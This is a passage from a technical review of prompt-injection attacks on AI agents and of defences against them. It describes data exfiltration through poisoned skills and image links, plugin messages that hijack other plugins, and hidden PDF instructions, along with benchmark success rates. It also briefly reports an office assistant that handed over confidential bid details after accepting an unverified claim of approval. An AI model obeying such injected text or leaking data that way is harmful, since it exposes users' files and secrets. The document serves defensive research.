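The manager asked her agent to email her the comparison, which seems safe because she is entitled to read everything in it. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that Copilot Cowork sent messages to the user's own account without asking permission, and that users couldn't change this setting. Microsoft's documentation, however, says Copilot Cowork asks before sending an email or posting a Teams message.

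PromptArmor's demonstration began with a poisoned skill. The user asked Cowork to review her week's work, and Cowork posted a recap to her own Teams account. The recap contained outside images whose addresses included download links to her files, which anyone could use without logging in. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker.

In this attack, Cowork sent the message to the right person, and the data left later through a different program. The attack didn't involve the file-sync service that let code in Cowork's sandbox reach an attacker's server. A rule that checks only the recipient misses this, because the message's contents also determine what the recipient's software will do. The user couldn't easily have checked the contents in Cowork either, since its record of the task didn't display them. Willison (2026) discussed the attack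 in May as an example of how hard it is to stop agents from leaking data.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, but so few trials leave its true success rate very uncertain. An attack that works only 55% of the time would succeed five times in a row about one time in 20. The trials also all used the same injection, five lines in an 81-line skill. PromptArmor's comparison of models is more informative. With Opus 4.7 selected, Cowork leaked more documents than in automatic mode, which switches between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, because it searched more thoroughly for the user's recent work.

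PromptArmor presented the leak as a risk of the product's design, not a specific bug, and reported no fix from Microsoft. PromptArmor suggested that administrators limit what users can access and block downloads of sensitive files, but blocking downloads also stops people from printing those files or opening them in Word and Excel. Removing outside images from messages the agent writes would be less disruptive, though the agent could still include links for the user to click.

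### Plugin interfaces inside a conversation

In these three cases, data left through something the model wrote. With an embedded component, such as a sortable price table from the supplier, the host also renders code from the plugin's maker. OpenAI launched its version of embedded components, ChatGPT Apps, in October 2025. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a shared standard, MCP Apps, that January, with support in Claude, ChatGPT, Visual Studio Code and the open-source agent Goose.

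Two flaws in 5ire, a desktop program that connects to MCP servers, show why the host must isolate content from plugins. PointGuard AI describes CVE-2026-22792, in which 5ire displayed an attacker's web code without removing the active parts. That code could use 5ire's own functions, including one that added MCP servers, and so run commands on the user's computer. The developers fixed this in version 0.15.3, and PointGuard AI found no public reports of attacks. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) mentions CVE-2025-58357, an earlier content-injection flaw in 5ire's chat page that attackers could reach through compromised MCP servers.

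MCP Apps avoids this by giving each interface a separate frame, which is a web page inside the host's page. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview*, the server declares the interface when it registers a tool, so the host can inspect the code in advance. When someone uses the tool, the host loads the interface in the frame and sends it the tool's arguments and result. The frame can't read the host's page, cookies or stored data. It communicates with the host only through a message channel, which the host can log.

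The frame has its own content security policy. Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* explains that developers list domains for data requests separately from domains for scripts, images and fonts. If they list none, the frame can't make outside connections. An image leak like EchoLeak's would then fail inside the frame.

This policy protects users better from outsiders than from the plugin's supplier. If an attacker gets text into an honest supplier's price table, the policy can stop that text from loading an image from the attacker's server. But a malicious supplier can add its own server to the list of allowed domains. It may not need to, since its MCP server already receives the model's tool calls. If the interface loads scripts from a listed domain, the supplier can also change them after the host has reviewed the code.

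Consent requirements are less consistent. Under MCP Apps, requiring approval when an interface calls a tool is optional for hosts. OpenAI tells developers to use ChatGPT's confirmation prompts for destructive actions and to require human confirmation for anything irreversible. For tools that need approval, ChatGPT previously loaded the tool's arguments into the interface before the user approved, so a refusal may have come too late to keep private data from the plugin's code. OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT so that the interface receives the arguments only after approval.

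### What the frame can still do

The frame can't read the rest of the conversation directly, but it has several powers that could help move data or influence the model:

| Power | Risk | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Call the plugin's tools | Sends data to the maker's server | The host can ask for approval |
| Add messages or context to the conversation | Influences the model's later actions | The host can log the message |
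| Ask the host to open a link | The address can carry data | The host can check the link |
| Contact listed domains | Sends data directly | The content security policy |

A developer can also make a tool visible only to the interface, which is useful for features the model doesn't need to know about, like a refresh button. A safeguard that examines only the model's tool calls would miss calls to these tools. An interface can also request access to the camera or microphone, according to a documentation page published under the name Model Context Protocol.

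A plugin can also send one version of a result to the model and another to the interface. The standard allows this so that the interface can display detailed data without filling the model's context. A dishonest supplier could show the manager one price and the model another, much as they could with a crafted Office file.

Little security testing of these interfaces has been published. The main study, *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026), examined ChatGPT Apps when the catalogue had 888 entries. In its attacks, the malicious plugin used a function that OpenAI provides for sending messages to the model, so it didn't need to break out of its frame. Those messages entered the same conversation that every other plugin uses.

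Many plugins use this function legitimately. A recipe plugin, for example, can ask the model to suggest substitute ingredients. But Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT also accepted undocumented settings for these messages. One gave a message the same priority as the platform's own instructions, and another hid it from the user. With these settings, a malicious plugin could make the model search for hotels in Osaka when the user later asked a different plugin for hotels in Tokyo. In a second attack, the malicious plugin made the model call another plugin's tools without the user asking.

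Both attacks worked on six ChatGPT models once the user had connected the malicious plugin. A plugin must pass OpenAI's review before it is publicly listed, but many plugins assemble their messages while running, often from text on the maker's server, so a reviewer can't know in advance what they will send. Wang and colleagues left data theft for future work, so their experiments are evidence only that one plugin can control calls to another.

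They reported the settings to OpenAI, but ChatGPT still accepted them when the paper came out. As a temporary measure, they suggest removing the undocumented settings and labelling each message with the plugin that sent it. Plugins would still share one conversation. MCP Apps also has a documented feature that lets an interface "quietly update the model's context".

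## Can models and filters reliably reject instructions hidden in documents?

Most of the leaks described so far began when a model followed text that a stranger had written. If the manager's agent always ignored the supplier's instructions in proposal.docx, the manager could connect it to her mail and private files with much less risk. Developers try to prevent such leaks by training the model to give some sources less authority, marking untrusted text in the prompt, or running a separate detector.

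### Ranking, marking and detection

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank text from tools. Developers teach a model this ranking by training it to ignore a document's instructions when they conflict with the user's request. StruQ, another method from 2024, used similar training examples. This training makes a model less likely to follow an instruction hidden in a document, but it can't keep the instruction out of the model's context.

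In marking, which requires no training, the host puts special marks around the document's text and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. Microsoft researchers published a version called spotlighting in 2024. A related method repeats the user's request after the document, so that the request is the last instruction the model reads.

A detector is a separate program, often a small model, that looks for signs of an attack in the content the agent receives or in the tool calls it is about to make. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines spotlighting with a detector called Prompt Shields. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "probes" that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and, in some products, a classifier that blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic also uses classifiers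 in its browser agent to look for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive parts of a page.

### Measuring attack success

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The rate depends on who or what judges success. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tests many models on 40 tasks, 19.6% of attacks succeeded when a language model judged the results, but 15.4% did when fixed rules were used. Models openly refused in at most 1.0% of runs, so a refusal would seldom alert the user to an attack in a document.

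An agent can also claim to have disclosed a secret without doing so. Zhou and colleagues therefore check the application's records in GreyZone, their set of attack scenarios.

A defence that blocks everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a useful test also measures how often the agent completes ordinary tasks and how often the defence raises a false alarm.

The choice of attacks matters even more. Many tests reuse a fixed set of known attacks, and developers may have trained their defence on the same or similar examples. In that case, a good result shows only that the defence stops familiar wording. A real attacker can rewrite a failed instruction and try again, so an adaptive test lets the attacker see what happened and revise the text.

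### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive tests on twelve published defences. Ten aimed to stop prompt injection, and the other two targeted jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work and gave it ample computing power. Automated attackers proposed text, scored the system's response and used the score to improve the next proposal. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition.

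Most of the defences were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the best, PIGuard, let through 71%. On a smaller set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario.

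The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of time, and their automated search could see each detector's confidence score, which a stranger who emails a document normally can't see. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often an attack would work on an ordinary user. The researchers also warn against comparing the defences by these rates, because the tests differed. Their main finding is that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is very weak evidence of how a defence will perform against an attacker who adapts.

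Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, which are easy to add and block unsophisticated attacks. But many of the successful attacks looked like routine office policy. A detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many harmless documents, and combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

### Success rates in 2026

Newer models resist hidden instructions much better than older ones. Anthropic reports two tests from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. The first uses 1,130 fixed attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on several models. The second, Shade, uses an automated attacker that improves with practice. For the coding test, Shade practised on earlier models in 40 scenarios, then made 200 attempts per scenario on each newer model.

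To compare results for one attempt with results for many, suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened in the others. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The last column of the table applies the formula to each measured single-attempt success rate.

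| Model | Attacks | Success per attempt | At least one success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 attempts | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Fixed | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Shade, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios in 200 | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 with probes | Shade, coding | 0.18% | 4 of 40 in 200 | 12 of 40 |
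| Claude Opus 4.8 | Shade, coding | 7.03% | 23 of 40 in 200 | 40 of 40 |

In the fixed test, the best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards of their own.

The Shade results may overstate how much Opus 5 improved. If Opus 4.8 was among the models used to develop Shade, the attacks may be tailored to Opus 4.8's weaknesses but not to Opus 5's.

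Attack success rates also depend on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When it operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards.

The largest improvement is in web browsing. VentureBeat reported that testers hijacked Opus 4.8 in the browser at a rate of 31% before safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attacks on Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios. The Opus 5 figure is for Anthropic's own software, which may include safeguards that the 31% leaves out. The test could also have missed rare vulnerabilities. If 2% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include none of them about 7% of the time.

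### When attempts aren't independent

In every row of the table, the formula predicts a higher attack success rate than the test found. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model, for which the gap grows with the number of attempts. A single strong attack worked 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

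The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of them can never succeed and each attempt in the other half succeeds 9.4% of the time, for the same average of 4.7%. Ten attempts then succeed in about 31% of scenarios, and no number of attempts can get past 50%. In general, if scenario $i$ has its own probability $p_i$ and $\bar p$ is the average over $m$ scenarios, then

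$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i)^n \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

This is little comfort to a company whose agent does one of the vulnerable tasks every day, because the relevant probability is the $p_i$ for that task, which may be far above the average.

Attempts are also correlated when the attacker keeps sending the same text. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured this on a very small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the attacks varied, attempts were close to independent, and the model obeyed at least once in ten attempts 99.6% of the time. When the attacker repeated a single prompt, the figure was 93.6%. A written warning in the prompt lowered the rate for varied attacks only to 99.4%. Large commercial models resist far better, so the pattern is likely to apply to them but the exact rates are not.

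Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each failure can raise $p$ for the next attempt. If the company notices the failures and blocks the sender, $p$ falls again. Anthropic argues that real attackers are usually worse off than its test attackers, since they don't know the victim's exact setup and risk discovery each time they try. That is reasonable for a company's private system, but if anyone can buy the product, an attacker can practise on their own account and send the victim only the version that worked.

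### Tests outside the laboratories

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people could adapt their attacks as they went. They made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked across several model families, so an attacker may not need to know which model the victim's agent uses.

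Opus 4.5's 0.5% attack success rate in the competition is much lower than the 4.7% for a single strong attack on the same model. The competition counted all participants' failed experiments, while the other test used only very strong attacks, so success rates depend on the attackers as well as the model.

Fixed collections of attacks also become outdated as developers improve their models, so Gray Swan repeats its competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in late 2025 and early 2026, then in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents set up the way companies deploy them.

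When an automated attack fails, the agent may have resisted it, or the attacking software may have been weak. In GreyZone, Zhou and colleagues built 46 scenarios to compare services that run such attacks, but they have so far reported only two runs, both with Promptfoo, which could read the agent's replies and adjust its attacks.

In one run, Promptfoo sent ten messages to Letta Code, a coding agent using the model GLM-5.3-Flash, and failed to get a secret key. In the other, it used the last of its five permitted messages to get confidential details of a planned bid from an office assistant using GLM-4.7. The assistant had refused at first, but then took the requester's word that they had approval. These messages came directly from a colleague's account, not from a document, and two runs are too few to estimate a general success rate. But the second run shows why a test shouldn't stop at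 the first refusal.

### Detectors that see a PDF's structure

A detector that reads only extracted text can't tell whether a sentence was visible on the page. *CrackedPDFs* tests whether a PDF's structure, such as the position and colour of its text, helps a detector find hidden instructions. The researchers generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions, and set aside 2,919 for the final test.

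They compared the detectors by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms:

| Detector | What it sees | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Extracted text | 0.39 |
| Logistic regression | Structure | 0.50 |
| XGBoost | Structure | 0.65 |
| Hybrid detector | Both | 0.96 |

PromptGuard, a prompt-injection detector, found only 25% of the files with hidden instructions. The hybrid detector missed two of 973 such files. File structure alone was a poor indicator of hidden instructions, probably because harmless PDFs can also contain unusual formatting.

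The comparison between text and structure is uneven because the researchers trained the hybrid on their own files but used PromptGuard as it was. The one text-only model they trained got a perfect score, but it relied partly on telltale words that their software had added to the injected files. The results therefore support using both text and structure, but don't show how much of the hybrid's advantage comes from structure.

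The hybrid also raised false alarms on 78 of the 1,946 harmless files, or 4%. Nearly all were among the 973 that the researchers had made as close matches for the injected files, judging by the accuracy reported for that half of the test. Even a 4% rate would be troublesome in an office. If one file in 1,000 contained an attack, the detector would raise about 40 false alarms for every real one.

The researchers didn't test scanned pages, PDFs from real organisations or attackers who adapt. They did leave some methods of hiding text out of the training data. One of these methods spelled out a message through the first letters of words or lines. For that method, the hybrid ranked the injected file above its harmless match only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

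### Tracing what caused an action

Suppose the manager's agent is about to send the comparison to the supplier's contracts desk. The recipient may look suspicious, but the manager may have asked the agent to send it there. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to determine this by rerunning the agent's last decision without the suspicious text.

AgentSentry pauses after a tool returns content and before the agent acts. It first replaces the manager's request with a question about whether the content tries to control the agent, and asks for the exact passages. It then removes those passages, restores her original request and lets the model decide again, without carrying out any tool calls. If $a$ is the action the agent originally proposed, the main score is

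$$S = \hat{p}(a \mid \text{her request, original text}) - \hat{p}(a \mid \text{her request, cleaned text})$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of reruns that propose exactly the same action. If the extra recipient disappears along with the passage, $S$ is high and the passage probably caused the action. If the manager had asked for that recipient herself, the action should survive and $S$ should be near zero. AgentSentry also looks for supporting evidence from the reruns without her request, and for gradual changes over several steps.

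When AgentSentry finds an attack, it removes the malicious passage and lets the agent continue. In one test, stopping the agent instead gave the same protection, but the agent completed only 55% of its tasks, compared with 92% when AgentSentry let it continue.

Zhang and colleagues compared AgentSentry with other defences on 949 fixed attack cases. These are the averages across three types of attack for Qwen3-Max, the newest of the three models they used:

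| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Harmless tasks disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 57.7% | 0% |
| Marking untrusted text | 28.1% | 60.3% | 0% |
| Text detector | 17.9% | 30.2% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 1.7% | 41.1% | 14.4% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 82.5% | 4.1% |

AgentSentry also stopped every fixed attack on the other two models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. It was less successful in harder tests. The researchers designed 36 attacks to exploit its weaknesses; 19 worked on an undefended agent, and two of those 19 also got past AgentSentry. Both supplied a false recipient as ordinary data, much like the forged senders in agent data injection, so there was no instruction to remove. In longer tasks, where the planted text took effect many steps later, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

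MELON's results are a reason to be cautious about AgentSentry's zero. MELON, one of the twelve defences Nasr and colleagues tested, also reruns the agent, replacing the user's request with a neutral one. It allowed only 1.7% of the fixed attacks here, but an adaptive search beat it 76% of the time on another model, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked. AgentSentry's own designers created the 19 targeted attacks used against it, which are too few to give a precise rate. AgentSentry might do better than MELON against a determined outside team, but that needs testing.

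The reruns also take time. On harmless tasks, AgentSentry increased the average time from 17 to 38 seconds, which may be acceptable for a contract comparison but annoying for a quick question.

### The value of a low success rate

The best argument for training, marking and detection is that they lower the risk without limiting what the agent can do. The manager can still email anyone and open any file. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were crude attempts to override the model's task, and good models already resist most attempts of that kind. Adding probes to Opus 5 cut the number of coding scenarios in which Shade succeeded from 13 to 4.

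Attackers can still make up for a low success rate by targeting many agents. If a planted text reaches 10,000 agents and works 0.2% of the time, about 20 of them will follow it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. These defences also mainly target instructions, so they offer less protection against false data or an extraction divergence.

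How useful these defences are therefore depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An attack success rate of 0.2% may be acceptable for an agent that summarises newsletters, where a mistake does little harm and someone can correct it. For an agent that pays invoices, one successful attack can be expensive and irreversible, so the company also needs limits that still work when the model follows a hidden instruction.

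## Can an agent be built so that document text cannot choose its actions?

One such limit is to fix the agent's actions before it opens any file. For the purchasing manager's request, the agent would first write a plan: open contract.docx, open proposal.docx, compare them, and email her the differences. The host would then carry out those steps and refuse any others. If the proposal contains an instruction to send a second email, the host won't send it, because the plan includes only one.

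The plan determines that an email goes out, but something still has to fill in the recipient and the text. If a model does that after reading the proposal, the supplier can influence both. Later designs therefore control the values in each tool call as well as the order of the calls.

### Two models, one without tools

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the agent between two models. The privileged model reads the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the text by name, such as "proposal text", and the host inserts the contents only when it runs a tool call.

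*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses small email tasks to show what this arrangement allows. The privileged model can forward three emails to a colleague by passing them on by name, without reading them. To send a summary instead, it asks the quarantined model to write one and passes that on by name too. An instruction hidden in the emails can spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but can't change who receives it.

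A third task is harder because the agent's next step depends on what a stranger wrote. The agent must check whether the emails ask for a meeting and, if so, create a calendar event. Costa and colleagues limit the quarantined model's reply to yes or no and pass it to the privileged model. A choice among $k$ fixed options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so a yes or no carries at most one, which is too little for an instruction. An attacker could still cause a false yes and get an unwanted meeting into the calendar.

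### CaMeL

Keeping the models apart protects the plan but not the data that moves through it. Researchers at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (2025) to protect both. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls itself.
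3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a fixed form, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it, and keeps track of those labels as the program uses the values.
5. Before each tool call, a policy receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it.

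In one sample program, the agent reads the messages in a chat channel, asks the quarantined model for Bob's email address, and sends Bob a note about a meeting. If an attacker had posted a false address for Bob in the channel, the program would still run its steps in the right order, but the note would go to the attacker. A policy that requires a trusted source for the recipient would block the note, because the address is labeled as coming from the channel. The policy would also block Bob's real address if it came from that channel, because it would have the same label.

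CaMeL did well on AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents under prompt injection, which has 97 user tasks and 70 tools in simulated workplaces and services (*AgentDojo*, 2024). According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of the benchmark's attacks and completes about as many tasks as an ordinary agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) does report some loss of utility, but calls it "comparatively modest".

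CaMeL also takes longer to run. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to the extra work of writing a program for each task, running it in the restricted interpreter, rewriting it after errors, and calling the second model.

Another limitation is that CaMeL's policies check each call separately, just before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues note that this makes it hard to require an agent to close or escalate every security ticket it opens. If a plan breaks a rule at its last step, the agent has also already carried out all the earlier ones. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a map of the orders in which its steps could run, and checks the rules against that map before any tool starts. If a sequence breaks a rule, the checker returns it so that the model can repair the plan. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it can reject some plans that are safe.

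### Two labels and a rule

CaMeL's labeling is a form of information-flow control, an older security technique in which software labels data by source and sensitivity to control where the data may go. Costa and colleagues use two labels. Integrity, $I(x)$, records whether data $x$ is trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$). Confidentiality, $C(x)$, is the set of people who may read it.

When a program or model mixes $x$ and $y$ into a new piece of data $z$, the result gets the more cautious label of each kind:

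$$I(z) = \begin{cases} T & \text{if } I(x) = I(y) = T \\ U & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad C(z) = C(x) \cap C(y)$$

Data combined from two sources is untrusted if either source is untrusted, and only people allowed to read both sources may read it. A model's output gets the combined labels of everything in its context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced the output.

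Suppose the manager's company keeps the contract confidential from the supplier. The labels would then be:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| contract.docx | Trusted | Manager, company lawyers |
| proposal.docx | Untrusted | Manager, company lawyers, supplier |
| The comparison | Untrusted | Manager, company lawyers |
| The supplier's contracts address, taken from the proposal | Untrusted | Manager, company lawyers, supplier |

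The strictest rule would allow an action with real consequences only if every part of the call were trusted. That would block the manager's own email, because the comparison includes the supplier's words. Costa and colleagues therefore also describe a finer rule, which lets the message contain untrusted text but not the recipient field. For a message $m$ to a recipient $r$, the host permits the call only if

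$$I(\text{call}) = T, \qquad I(r) = T \qquad \text{and} \qquad r \in C(m)$$

The first condition means that the model had no untrusted text in its context when it chose to send the email. The manager's address comes from her account, and she is allowed to read the comparison, so the email to her goes through. An email to the contracts address fails because the address came from the proposal. If the manager typed that address herself, the second condition would hold but the third would still fail, because the comparison includes contract terms that the supplier is not allowed to read.

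These rules cover data that the agent sends, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the manager tells the agent to email the supplier only when the contract price is higher than the proposed one, a supplier who knows of this instruction can infer from an email that the contract price is higher. Costa and colleagues accept this leak. Preventing it would mean that, once the agent has read something confidential, it could take almost no action that an outsider can see.

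### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built these rules into an agent called FIDES. It gives the planning model a name in place of a tool's result only if showing the result would make the model's context less trusted. For example, the model could read the contract directly but see only a name for the proposal. If the model requests the proposal itself, the host shows it, but the context becomes untrusted and the host refuses any later call that requires a trusted context.

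They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks. FIDES fell for 21 with its rules turned off and none with them on. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
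| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average | 84% | 42% | 50% |

The paper emphasises that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same kind of rules. For a company without such rules, the drop in completed tasks from 84% to 50% is more relevant. A better planning model reduces this loss. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, mainly because o1 was better at working with hidden values. Newer models may do better still.

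The count of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the test couldn't show what happens when a label is wrong. AgentDojo's automatic scoring also counted three successful attacks, which the researchers excluded after reviewing them by hand. The kinds of attack they excluded included those that only changed the wording of an answer, which the rules don't try to prevent. They also left out the yes-or-no replies, because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them.

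### ROPE

FIDES loses utility partly because the planning model can't freely read what it needs. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read everything and change its plan as it goes, but checks where the important values in each call came from.

Their system, ROPE, requires a list, made once for each set of tools, of every tool that changes something and its sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. Each of these arguments has a default rule. For each task, a model called the router reads the user's request and trusted account details, but nothing the agent fetches, and adjusts the rules to suit the request. Most rules accept values from one or more of three sources:

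- the request itself and the user's verified identity
- messages from a sender the user named, if the mail system has authenticated that sender
- protected records of the user's own actions, such as past orders

Before a sensitive call, ordinary code checks, without using a model, that each value appears in full in an accepted source. Rewording an attack therefore can't change whether a given value passes, though it may still change what the agent tries to do.

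ROPE accepts the manager's own address and rejects the contracts address from the proposal. It would reject the contracts address even if she told the agent to use the address in the proposal, because it treats an unsigned file as a block that anyone may have written in. If she asked the agent to use the address in an email from a named contact at the supplier, ROPE could accept it.

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE mainly on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent has to revise its plan as it reads. These are some of the results with GPT-4o-mini:

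| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| Spotlighting | 36.7% | 46.8% |
| DRIFT, a plan-first defence | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |

Across four models, agents with ROPE completed 59% to 84% as many tasks as undefended agents, and at most 0.3% of attacks succeeded. An automated attacker that revised its text over six rounds did little better. Six rounds is a short test compared with the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues, and some of ROPE's designers helped build both AgentDyn and the attacker. Still, ROPE's structure gives a reason to expect the result to hold, which a detector's low score doesn't provide.

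CaMeL scored zero on AgentDyn but did well on AgentDojo, probably because, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, it doesn't suit open-ended agents that decide on their tool calls as they work. The four models were also fairly old, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the cost will fall as models get better at planning and writing code.

### ClawGuard

In Zhao and colleagues' ClawGuard, the user approves the limits. Before the agent uses any tool, its model uses the request to draft lists of the commands, files and network addresses that the task needs. The user can edit the lists before confirming them. ClawGuard then blocks calls that match a forbidden entry, allows calls that match only permitted entries, and requires the user's approval for all other calls. A company can add fixed rules that no task can override, such as a ban on reading stored passwords.

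ClawGuard added little protection against attacks in web pages and documents, because the five models already resisted at least 92.8% of them in every test. It helped more against poisoned tools and skills. Averaged across the models, it raised the share of attacks prevented from 57% to 87% on a test of malicious skills, and from 62% to 90% on one of two tests with MCP tools.

Most of the remaining attacks changed a judgement the agent made and didn't need a forbidden action. In one, a skill for editing Word files contained an instruction, presented as company policy, to delete paragraphs that mentioned topics such as climate or diversity. The user had asked the agent to edit the document, so the lists permitted the deletions.

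ClawGuard kept 87.4% of normal task completion when every approval request was refused, and 95.1% when up to three per task were granted. Every request was also refused in the security tests, so their results correspond to the 87.4% figure. A user who approves requests will complete more tasks, but may also approve an attack. ClawGuard used about 5% more tokens.

ClawGuard's lists also don't clearly cover the manager's problem. They restrict tools, files and network addresses, but the supplier wants to change an email's recipient. If the task permits the mail tool, an email to the contracts address may use the same tool and mail server as an email to the manager. Someone would have to add a rule for recipients.

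### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it trusts | What it checks before a call | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | The request, the tools and the labels on data | Whether the labels permit the call, its arguments and its recipients | 50% of tasks completed, against 84% (GPT-4o, AgentDojo) |
| ROPE | The request, named senders, protected records | Whether each sensitive value appears in an accepted source | 45% of tasks completed, against 53% (GPT-4o, AgentDyn) |
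| ClawGuard | The request and the rules the user confirms | Tools, files and network addresses | 5% to 13% of normal task completion, about 5% more tokens |

The table's figures come from different tasks and models, so they don't rank the designs. Peer review of the evidence is also uneven. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, lists CaMeL as peer-reviewed but FIDES as an unrefereed preprint. It advises more caution about research on runtime enforcement and information flow because so much of it is unreviewed.

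### Checking a value against a fixed list

All these designs check whether anyone authorised the values in a call. Mellafe Zuvic found that LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit lack this check by default.

Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to a simulated merchant system and supplied a fixed model output that asked to pay the merchant's income into an unapproved account. LangChain made the change, and LlamaIndex had the same gap in a similar test. The Stripe toolkit matters most because it can move money. It limits which actions an agent can take, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount or customer the model writes. Stripe's servers may add checks that aren't in the public code.

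The proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is a short program between the model and the tools. It refuses any call that uses a tool not on the operator's list, contains a restricted value outside an approved set, or makes a payment above a limit. Some actions also need a key from outside the model, which prevents accidental repeats. If anything goes wrong during the check, ScopeGate refuses the call. In the LangChain test, it blocked the change because the account wasn't in the approved set.

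ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. An attacking model that saw the reason for each refusal made another 29 unauthorised attempts, which also failed. An earlier version had accepted a payment amount that wasn't a number, so ordinary code needs testing as well. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in the test, but a check that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still pass a test that small about one time in 18.

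Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of the policy should come from a model, because an injection that corrupts the call could corrupt the policy too. ROPE and ClawGuard use a model to prepare rules. Their designers respond that the model does this before it reads anything an attacker could have written, which answers the objection about injection.

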